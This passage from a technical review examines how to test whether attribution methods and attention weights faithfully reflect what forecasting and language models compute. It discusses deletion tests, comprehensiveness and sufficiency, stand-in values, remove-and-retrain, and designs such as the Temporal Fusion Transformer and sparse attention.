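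Baer and colleagues also ran a deletion test on their synthetic series, and the results contradicted the planted answer. AUPRC was higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for the other class in six of eight. Series by series, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a method that does well on one of these tests won't necessarily do well on the other.

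### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, split the deletion test into two questions. Let R be the inputs that an attribution marks as most important, and p the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(all inputs) − p(all inputs except R)

sufficiency = p(all inputs) − p(R only)

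High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction should suffer without the important inputs. Low sufficiency is good, because those inputs should be nearly enough by themselves. (The name is confusing, since the number measures how far they fall short.)

Suppose a hospital model gives a patient a 0.90 probability of deteriorating. Deleting the fifth of time steps with the highest attribution scores lowers the probability to 0.35, while keeping only that fifth gives 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The table adds a second, invented attribution that marks a different fifth of the same record.

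| Attribution | p without its top fifth | p with only its top fifth | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Rival | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that one attribution can beat another on comprehensiveness but lose to it on sufficiency. In their view, this happens because the two tests check different claims, not because of measurement error. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the steps the attribution marks, and sufficiency tests whether those steps are enough for the prediction. When steps carry redundant information, they can be sufficient without being necessary. If a fever shows up clearly on both Monday and Tuesday, for example, Monday alone may be enough for the prediction, but deleting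 Monday does not change it.

The choice of a fifth is arbitrary. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and report the same figures for random scores. On film reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME, using one model for both:

| Scores | AUPRC against words that people marked | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
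| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

AUPRC measures plausibility here because the reference is what human readers marked, not something planted in the data. Attention looked more plausible than LIME, but removing the words LIME found hurt the prediction more.

Forecasts have no class probability, so *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) adapts both measures to forecasting. It also compares all methods with the same share of inputs marked, between 13.9% and 20.4% depending on the dataset, because a method that marks more of the series would otherwise have an advantage.

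### Why removal is hard in a time series

A sentence with a word missing is still a fairly normal input for a language model, but a forecaster usually needs a number for every hour, so the tester has to fill the gap. In the load example, a load of zero means that a whole region used no electricity, which never occurs in the training data. A temperature of zero describes an ordinary frosty morning, so it adds information instead of removing it. The average value produces a flat stretch that may look like a broken sensor, and random noise produces jumps that real demand never makes. The output then partly reflects how the model extrapolates to unusual series.

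Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, though in images. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with the image's average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

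Neighbouring steps can cause the opposite error, making an important hour look unimportant. If a test deletes the load at 08:00 but keeps 07:00 and 09:00, the model can nearly recover the missing value. Deleting the whole morning avoids this but makes the series less realistic. Results therefore depend on whether an attribution marks scattered points or long blocks, which has little to do with faithfulness. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that when steps are correlated over time, existing methods mix a step's direct effect with its effect through other steps. It traces this problem to how the methods compute scores, either by filling gaps without regard to the remaining values or by taking gradients at unrealistic inputs, rather than to the use of one score per step. It proposes a different standard, faithfulness to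 a graph of dependencies.

Some recent work tries to make the stand-in more realistic. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that conventional masking moves series further from the original data than its own method does. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a generative model to fill in a deleted region with plausible values, then checks whether replacing the regions with the highest attributions changes the prediction most. It beat twelve other methods on this test, but it had an advantage because its attributions use the same kind of removal. A realistic filling can also hide an input's importance. If the generator reconstructs a deleted hour from the neighbouring hours, the prediction stays the same even when the model relied on that hour.

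### The stand-in value can reverse the ranking

*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) hypothesized that one stand-in isn't enough. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using five attribution methods, six kinds of stand-in and four datasets. Their models were convolutional networks, but the same choice of stand-in arises when testing transformers. The table gives average degradation scores for one of the networks on Wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing.

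| Attribution method | Zeros | Local average | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.278 | 0.058 | −0.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.079 | 0.054 | −0.098 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.177 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradient | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Occlusion is the best method when the test inserts zeros (first column) and the worst when it inserts noise (last column), even though the attributions are identical in all three columns. Whether a paper recommended occlusion or warned against it would therefore depend on which of these two columns it reported.

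The averages also hide differences between classes. On another dataset, FordA, occlusion scored 0.205 with zeros inserted. When Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, the result was −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. They think classifiers learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a model treats a flat stretch as a sign that a machine is healthy, inserting zeros into a healthy machine's record confirms the prediction, however good the attribution is.

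Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, varied the baseline that the attribution method itself uses to represent absence, choosing either zeros or the average training series. The choice made little difference in most combinations of dataset and classifier, so the reversals aren't universal. But for one classifier of weightlifting movements, the zero baseline did better under two kinds of replacement and the average baseline did better under two others. In another case, a classifier's accuracy began to recover as the test corrupted more of the series, whereas deletion curves assume that accuracy keeps falling. The researchers suspect that their results were unstable because they left out the noise that one test's original procedure adds to the series during training.

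### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for several shares, with five training runs each. If accuracy drops sharply, the attribution identified pixels that carried useful information. Retraining makes the altered test images similar to those the network learned from.

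A small experiment shows why retraining helps. The data had 16 variables, of which only four carried information. The experiment tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless variables first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as variables were removed in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the useless 75% of variables were gone. On real images, ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings.

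Because ROAR retrains the model, it no longer tests the original one. For example, a forecaster might use only yesterday's load, even though last week's load carries the same information. A faithful attribution would assign no importance to last week's load. But when ROAR deletes yesterday's load, the new model learns to use last week's instead and accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem with redundant inputs, and they test several levels of removal to detect drops in accuracy that appear only after more inputs are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. That is useful for choosing which sensors to keep, but much less useful for finding out why a particular model raised an alarm. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for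 Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar trade-off by measuring the effect of removal on a separate model trained with masked inputs.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test that leaves the inputs unchanged. The test replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compares the attributions before and after. What a model has learned is in its weights, so a faithful attribution should change. For example, the gradient of the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new attribution. A second test trains a model on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real relationship between inputs and labels, and compares its attributions with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

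Some popular methods failed this test, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's weights and training data. An attribution map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't explain what the trained one learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to an image transformer with built-in attributions and found that the attributions changed considerably.

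Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. Attention weights come from the query and key matrices, so randomising those matrices will usually change the weights, but the weights can still be a poor guide to how much each input contributes. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

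### Keeping the amount of information equal

Language models raise a further problem of fairness between methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time from the tokens before it. They start from an existing "soft" test. Instead of deleting a fixed share of words, this test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks the rest by setting their vectors to zero. It then measures the distance D between the model's original probabilities for the next token and its new ones. With D₀ as the distance when every word is blank, the two measures are:

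soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀, keeping the words with high scores

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀, removing the words with high scores

High values are good for both, unlike in the original version of sufficiency.

The soft sufficiency test is flawed because it keeps more words for methods with larger scores. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and between 18 and 21 with four gradient methods. Random scores got a higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods, because the test kept about four times as much text.

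The remedy, which Huang and Chan proposed in January 2026, is to raise every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average comes out at a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 of four words on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.8 words in the same order of preference. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

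After this correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both language models in the main comparison, as they should. On soft comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, and Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods misplace the most important words or the models need more context. They admit that text with blanked vectors may still differ from anything the model normally receives. The correction also changes the size of the scores, so the test can't show whether a score of 0.8 means twice the effect of 0.4.

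Their experiments include a variant of the test that blanks words while keeping the attention weights frozen at their original values. Freezing the weights prevents the model from shifting its attention to another word, as it normally can, so the change in output comes mainly from the lost content. This variant seems more relevant to an attribution meant to describe the original computation. The ordinary version is the right one for predicting what the model would do without the word.

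### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models, reduced the various ideas of faithfulness to two conditions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a model, a set of allowed interventions (such as removing certain inputs) and a tolerance ξ.

Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of each allowed intervention to within the tolerance:

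|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for an output before softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Δℓ is the change in ℓ when the model runs on the altered input, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies, calculated without that run. In the hospital example, the fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.35 is a fall of 2.8 in log odds, which is the raw score of a two-class model. If the attributions of the deleted steps add up to 2.5, the gap is 0.3, so the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with 0.1. Comprehensiveness would be 0.55 whether the attributions added up to 2.5 or to 25.

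Validity means that the model learned to handle the altered inputs during training. Replacing values in a load series with zeros fails this condition if the training data had no such gaps. Training the model with missing inputs is one way to satisfy it.

Madsen and colleagues define an input's attribution as the change in ℓ when only that input is removed. For single removals, the predicted and observed changes are therefore the same number, so the condition can fail only when several inputs are removed at once. In the earlier example with three copies of "great", removing any one copy changes nothing, so each has an attribution of zero. Their sum predicts no change when all three are removed, but the output falls from 2 to 0.

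Completeness is a narrow case of agreement, in which the only intervention replaces every input with its baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that some studies use completeness to test faithfulness, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass this test trivially. Infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, comes much closer to testing agreement in full, because it alters the input in many random ways and averages the squared gap between the predicted and observed changes in output.

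The two conditions sort the tests as follows:

| Test | Does it check agreement? | Are the altered inputs valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted ground truth | No, it compares scores with the designer's plan | It needs no altered inputs |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Only the order of the scores | Rarely, and it depends on the stand-in |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Only whether the marked inputs matter together | Rarely, and sufficiency removes most of the input |
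| Infidelity | Yes, including the size of the effect | Depends on the alterations |
| Soft tests with equal retention | The order and relative spread of the scores | Doubtful, since blanked vectors are unusual |
| Remove-and-retrain | No, it measures a different model | Yes, for the retrained model |
| Randomisation checks | No, they test whether attributions depend on the weights | They need no altered inputs |

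None of these tests both checks the size of the effects on the original model and guarantees valid inputs, though infidelity could if the model had trained on the alterations. Madsen and colleagues use this gap to argue that post hoc methods can't guarantee faithfulness, because gradients describe tiny changes when people usually care about whole inputs, and occlusion relies on stand-ins that the model has never seen. They accept that such methods can succeed in a given case. Their argument is fair within its limits, but a built-in attribution also has to predict what happens when inputs are removed before its faithfulness can be guaranteed.

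The definition also doesn't specify which interventions to use or what tolerance to allow. An attribution could be accurate when one hour of data is removed and badly wrong when a whole day is. Shanklin and colleagues argue that only the attribution's intended use can settle these choices. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed an intervention for this that replaces groups of the applicant's details with those of an approved reference applicant. A nurse who suspects that a loose sensor set off a hospital alarm would need a different intervention, one that removes that sensor's readings for the past hour and leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

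## Which changes to attention make its weights track importance?

Attention weights track importance better when the vectors they apply to stay distinct, either because each variable has its own memory or because training keeps the vectors for different time steps from becoming alike. Sharing values between heads removes one source of error, while sparse attention helps less than expected. But changing attention alone can't make a weight measure how much an input contributes to the output, because later layers still transform the combined vectors.

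### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

The best-known design of this kind is the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019; journal version 2021). It forecasts many steps ahead from mixed inputs, which for a grocery chain might be fixed facts about each shop, past sales, and holidays known in advance. The model has one set of weights for variables and another for time steps, whereas an ordinary transformer that merges all variables into one vector per step can only weight the steps.

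Variable selection comes first:

1. The model turns each variable j at time t into a vector ξₜ⁽ʲ⁾.
2. A small network receives all of these vectors together (written Ξₜ), along with a summary c of the fixed facts. Softmax turns its output into one weight per variable: vₜ = softmax(GRN(Ξₜ, c)).
3. Each variable's vector also passes through a small network of its own, which gives ξ̃ₜ⁽ʲ⁾.
4. The model adds up the results under the weights: ξ̃ₜ = Σⱼ vₜ⁽ʲ⁾ ξ̃ₜ⁽ʲ⁾.

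GRN stands for gated residual network, the building block of the whole model:

GRN(a, c) = LayerNorm(a + GLU(η)), where η = W₁ ELU(W₂a + W₃c + b₂) + b₁

GLU(η) = σ(W₄η + b₄) ⊙ (W₅η + b₅)

ELU is a simple nonlinear function, LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, which act as gates. When the gates are close to 0, the block adds almost nothing to its input a. This lets the model skip processing that is unnecessary for a small or noisy dataset.

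Next, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and carries a memory forward) picks up local patterns. Its outputs go to the attention layer, which Lim and colleagues changed so that all m heads share one value matrix:

H = [ (1/m) Σₕ Aₕ ] V W_V

Aₕ is the matrix of attention weights in head h, and W_V is the shared value matrix. This layer uses the average of the weights over heads, whereas in an ordinary transformer that average is misleading.

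Lim and colleagues also gave their model only one attention layer, to preserve explainability, while the transformer they compared it with had three. The attention output then passes through another gate, another gated residual network and a linear layer that produces the forecast.

The forecast consists of three numbers per future step, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The training loss for percentile q is

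q · max(0, y − ŷ) + (1 − q) · max(0, ŷ − y)

where y is the true value and ŷ the forecast. For the 90th percentile, forecasting one unit too low costs 0.9 and one unit too high costs 0.1. On four datasets, the losses at the 50th and 90th percentiles (P50 and P90) were on average 7% and 9% below those of the next best model. The table gives the P90 losses, scaled by the size of the true values.

| Dataset | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Next best model |
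|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Road traffic | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Grocery sales | 0.147 | 0.152 |
| Stock volatility | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Lim and colleagues then replaced one component at a time and retrained the model. Replacing the LSTM or the attention layer raised P90 loss the most, by more than 6% on average and more than 20% on some datasets. Using the same selection weights for every input raised it by 4.1%, and removing the gates raised it by 1.9%. On the electricity dataset, however, P50 loss fell without the LSTM.

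These results show that weights that adapt to the input make the forecasts more accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with equal weights showed something similar for text. This is a reason to consider the weights as a measure of importance, but a weight can improve accuracy without measuring importance well.

### Three uses of the weights

Lim and colleagues demonstrated three ways to use the weights. They first collected the selection weights over a whole test set to rank the variables. For grocery sales, past sales had the highest median weight among the past inputs (0.324), followed by national holidays (0.138). For electricity, the hour of the day (0.462) ranked above past electricity use (0.359).

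The attention weights, plotted by time lag, showed clear peaks at daily intervals for electricity and traffic, and a weaker weekly pattern for grocery sales. For stock volatility, the weights were nearly flat, as if the model were taking a moving average.

The last use was to detect unusual periods, by comparing the attention pattern p at each moment with the average pattern p̄:

distance = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼ p̄ⱼ))

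The distance is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance for the S&P 500 index between 2001 and 2015 rose during periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis.

All three uses produce sensible results, which is evidence that the weights are plausible. Lim and colleagues did not test whether the weights are faithful, since they never removed a highly weighted variable or time step to see whether the forecast changed.

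### What the weights leave out

The design gives several reasons to doubt that either set of weights measures contributions. The electricity and traffic datasets each have a single fixed input, the identity of the customer or road, and its published weight is 1.000. Softmax over one item always gives 1, so the weight would be the same even if the input had no effect on the forecast. Past, future and fixed inputs also have separate softmax functions, so a weight of 0.138 among past inputs and one of 0.220 among future inputs aren't on the same scale.

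A variable can also matter without having much weight. The network in step 2 sets the weights from all the variables, so one variable can change the weights of the others. A holiday flag might have a weight of 0.02 and still change the forecast a lot if switching it on moved weight from yesterday's load to the hour of the day.

The attention weights have a different problem, because the LSTM mixes time steps before attention begins. Jain and Wallace found the same weakness in recurrent text models, and using a single attention layer doesn't remove it.

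The forecast can even bypass attention. A gated connection carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer to the end of the model:

ψ̃ = LayerNorm(φ̃ + GLU(ψ))

φ̃ comes from the LSTM, and ψ comes from the attention layer and the network after it. If the gate is nearly closed, the forecast depends almost entirely on φ̃, yet the attention weights still add up to 1 and may show a neat daily pattern. Anyone reading the weights would therefore need to check the gates too. Since both sets of weights are positive, neither can show that an input pushed the forecast down.

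People nevertheless read the weights as importance. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) uses the selection weights to rank the inputs of a model of river flow. Precipitation ranks first and sunlight second, while temperature gets little weight. The study also ranks three sources of precipitation data. That ranking is harder to trust, because the sources measure the same rain, and a model could divide weight between near-duplicate inputs in many ways without changing its forecasts much.

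Sun, Feng and Benner (2026), in *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer*, extend the design to physical systems with several outputs. They place the outputs one after another in a single sequence, so the attention matrix has an entry for each pair of outputs at each pair of times. They read these entries as correlations between outputs. The forecasts are accurate, with average errors of 1.9% to 5.4% on a standard chaotic system. However, the LSTM still runs before attention, so in the combined sequence it can mix information from different outputs as well as different times.

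Such weights aren't difficult to test. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregularly sampled series, adapts Serrano and Smith's erasure test. It compares the forecasting error after erasing the three most attended variables with the error after erasing the three least attended, and reports that the results support its weights. Forecasting error is an indirect measure, though, because removing a variable can change a forecast considerably without making it worse. Hertel and colleagues compared the Temporal Fusion Transformer's selection weights with a known answer, in an experiment related to their work on training with missing inputs.

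### A separate memory for each variable

An ordinary LSTM blends all variables in one memory, so nothing computed from that memory can separate them again. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, gave each variable its own. Their model, IMV-LSTM, isn't a transformer, but it shows what attention can do when the variables stay apart. The candidate update to the memory h of variable n uses only that variable's past memory and new value x:

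jₜⁿ = tanh(Wⁿ hₜ₋₁ⁿ + Uⁿ xₜⁿ + bⁿ)

In one version, IMV-Tensor, the gates that control what each memory keeps are also separate, so the model amounts to several LSTMs side by side. In the other, IMV-Full, the gates depend on all variables, so only IMV-Tensor fully separates the variables. For example, if high load causes the gates in IMV-Full to discard past temperatures, the temperature memory depends on load. Guo and colleagues argue that this is harmless because gates only scale a memory, but the scaling itself carries information.

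Attention then works in two stages. For each variable, it averages the memories over time and produces a forecast μₙ from that variable alone. A second softmax gives each variable a weight πₙ, and the final forecast is

ŷ = Σₙ πₙ μₙ

This is much closer to a contribution than anything in the Temporal Fusion Transformer, because no layer follows the weights. If load alone predicts 9 GW and has a weight of 0.7, and temperature alone predicts 8 GW and has a weight of 0.3, the forecast is 6.3 + 2.4 = 8.7 GW. The two products satisfy completeness because they add up to the forecast.

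However, they don't satisfy agreement. If temperature is missing and load gets all the weight, the forecast rises to 9 GW, but according to the products it should fall by 2.4 GW. This happens because softmax necessarily redistributes the missing variable's weight to the others.

Guo and colleagues found the raw weights hard to interpret for another reason. On data from a solar power plant, the weights of different variables varied so much from case to case that their distributions overlapped. They therefore also trained a single importance score per variable for the whole dataset. For each training case, it combines the weight with how well the variable's own forecast fitted the true outcome y:

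qₙ ∝ πₙ · p(y | variable n)

If two variables have equal weights, but one variable's forecast made the true value four times as likely as the other's did, they score 0.8 and 0.2. A variable's importance is its average score over all cases. This gives a clearer ranking, but it describes the training data as a whole and can't explain a single forecast. It also gives variables higher scores for accurate forecasts, while a faithful attribution should reflect a variable's full contribution even when the forecast is wrong.

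To test the ranking, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the top half of the variables and compared its error with the error from using the half that correlated most strongly with the target. The table gives root mean squared errors for IMV-Tensor.

| Variables kept | Air pollution | Solar power | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 |
| Top half by learned importance | 24.12 | 157.64 | 0.007 |
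| Top half by correlation | 24.84 | 161.98 | 0.013 |

The learned ranking lost almost no accuracy and beat correlation each time. With all variables, the model also had lower errors than every competing model on these datasets, including boosted decision trees (25.28, 164.10 and 0.017), so separating the variables didn't reduce accuracy here.

The evidence for faithfulness is weaker. Like Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test, this test measures a newly trained model. Guo and colleagues also didn't try a random half of the variables or the lowest-ranked half, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from the ranking and how much from variables that duplicate one another.

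### Keeping the time steps distinct

Separate memories solve the mixing of variables, but each memory still mixes time steps. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* addresses this for text, again with LSTMs. It measures how similar the vectors in a sequence are by their conicity, which is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of them all:

conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

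Conicity is 1 if all vectors point the same way, and 0.1 for a hundred vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 on the study's datasets, which helps explain why shuffling their attention weights often changed little.

The study tries two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the sum s of the earlier ones:

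hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ·s / s·s) s

The diversity LSTM adds a penalty of λ times the conicity to the training loss without changing the network, so the model can keep some similarity between hidden states where it helps. The penalty reduced conicity by 71% to 93%.

Accuracy mostly stayed close to the ordinary LSTM's. The table includes the diabetes task from the 2019 dispute and a task that involves answering questions about news articles, on which accuracy was clearly lower.

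| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Diabetes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 87.1% |
| Questions about news | 63.1% | 58.2% | 54.3% |

The diversity penalty made the output more sensitive to shuffled and erased weights and also brought attention closer to other measures of importance. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on restaurant and business reviews and from 0.65 to 0.76 on diabetes data. The correlation with integrated gradients followed the same trend. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

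The weights also became more plausible. In the reviews, the ordinary LSTM put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation, the diversity version put 3.1% there, and human judges preferred the new weights for 72% of the examples.

This is some of the best evidence that a change to a model can improve its attention weights, because the erasure, shuffling and gradient results agree. But distinct vectors aren't necessarily local. The tenth word's vector could differ from all the others and still contain information from the first nine. The erasure test can't detect this, because it removes the vector and not the word. The agreement with gradients at the input is more reassuring, although gradients have their own weaknesses.

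The study tested only text, and time series might be harder. For example, electricity load at 07:00 and 08:00 is usually similar, so a penalty on similar vectors could force the model to exaggerate small differences.

### Sparse attention

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Sparse attention replaces it with a function that does, in the hope that a few non-zero weights will point to the few inputs that mattered. The usual choice is sparsemax, which picks the set of weights p closest to the raw scores z, among those that are non-negative and sum to 1:

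sparsemax(z) = argminₚ ‖p − z‖²

Sparsemax turns attention scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 into weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. It turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this hope in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using LSTMs and transformers on three text classification datasets. They first used gradients to measure how widely the influence on each internal vector was spread across the input words, as an entropy that would be 0 if a single word had all the influence and 1 if every word had the same. Sparsemax hardly changed this entropy. On long film reviews, it went from 0.76 to 0.72 for transformers and from 0.71 to 0.72 for LSTMs. Sparse weights therefore picked out a few vectors, but each vector still depended on many words.

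Meister and colleagues then varied the sparsity of attention and compared the attention weights with the importance of the input words. On long film reviews, the correlation fell as attention became sparser. They suggest that the model compensates by spreading information differently across its internal vectors. This is plausible, because a classifier that can use only three vectors does better if those three summarise the whole text.

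One of Meister and colleagues' supporting results is doubtful. They write that importance spreads over more words as sparsity rises, but the correlations they report between sparsity and spread are all negative (−0.41 to −0.94), which would mean the opposite. Their case against sparse attention doesn't depend on this result, but that case isn't conclusive. They accept that gradients aren't a ground truth, and they mention a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did make attention more useful as an explanation.

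Later work makes every layer sparse instead of only the final average. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a trained language model and add an on-off switch to each connection between two positions:

output = [G ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

Each entry of G is 1 (an open connection) with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) and 0 otherwise. Further training minimises the expected number of open connections while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. The penalty on open connections automatically increases while the loss is below this limit and decreases when the loss is above it.

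GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

This design avoids two of the problems with sparsemax. The switches act after softmax, so the remaining weights don't have to sum to 1. If the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and only the first switch is open, the head uses only the 0.67. If all the switches are closed, the head uses nothing, so it doesn't have to put excess weight on an attention sink. Transformers move information between positions only through attention, so closing connections in every layer also limits the mixing that undermined sparse attention in Meister and colleagues' experiments.

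To check whether the sparse models were simpler to explain, Draye and colleagues replaced the activity of individual components with activity from an altered prompt. They looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. This test intervenes on the model, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation with gradients.

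The method still doesn't produce a score for each input. An open connection shows that information can pass from one position to another, but not how much that information changes the output. Value vectors and feed-forward blocks work as before. The method also needs a trained model and a further round of training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as its main drawback. Draye and colleagues tested only language models.

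### Taking the keys from a coarser forecast

CrossScaleNet, which Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, designed for time series, changes what attention compares. In ordinary self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the input, so a past hour can get a high weight merely because it resembles another hour. In CrossScaleNet, the keys come from a forecast:

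1. The model makes versions of the input at several time scales and splits each into a trend and a seasonal part.
2. It makes a rough forecast from the coarsest version, without attention.
3. At the other scales, it cuts the series into short stretches called patches. The queries and values come from the patches, and the keys come from the rough forecast, stretched to the same length.
4. A second attention step does the same within each patch, with keys from the seasonal part of the rough forecast.
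5. A final layer combines the forecasts from all scales.

Delibasoglu and Heintz argue that this ties attention to patterns that matter for prediction, but their argument has a gap because the weight on a past patch depends on the piece of forecast that happens to line up with it, and only indirectly on what the patch contains. The rough forecast also goes straight to the final layer, so part of the output never passes through attention.

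To test the weights, Delibasoglu and Heintz generated eight datasets with known important lags. In one, lags 1 to 15 determined the target. In another, only lags 71 to 77 did, and the others included scattered lags and mixtures. This set-up is good because it covers both recent and distant steps. But they compared the attention maps with the true lags only by eye, although they could have computed AUPRC. They judge CrossScaleNet's maps the best and say that the Temporal Fusion Transformer struggled on two datasets in particular. They admit that their own model doesn't always find the exact steps.

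They do report comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) on two real datasets. They compare against the attention weights of iTransformer and PatchTST, another patch-based forecaster.

| Dataset and share of steps marked | Measure | CrossScaleNet | iTransformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 10% | Comprehensiveness | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.101 |
| Electricity, 10% | Sufficiency | 0.591 | 0.724 | 0.677 |
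| Electricity, 50% | Comprehensiveness | 0.430 | 0.496 | 0.418 |
| Electricity, 50% | Sufficiency | 0.331 | 0.393 | 0.371 |
| Air pollution, 10% | Comprehensiveness | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Air pollution, 10% | Sufficiency | 0.484 | 0.674 | 0.550 |
| Air pollution, 50% | Comprehensiveness | 0.432 | 0.175 | 0.519 |
| Air pollution, 50% | Sufficiency | 0.389 | 0.656 | 0.203 |

CrossScaleNet did best on every measure with 10% or 20% of the steps marked, but lost three of the four comparisons at 50%. These scores are hard to compare across models because a model that reacts strongly to any missing data will have high comprehensiveness even if its weights are poor. A random ranking for each model would have shown how much of its score came from the weights, but the comparison doesn't include one. iTransformer is also a weak baseline here because its attention compares variables, not time steps.

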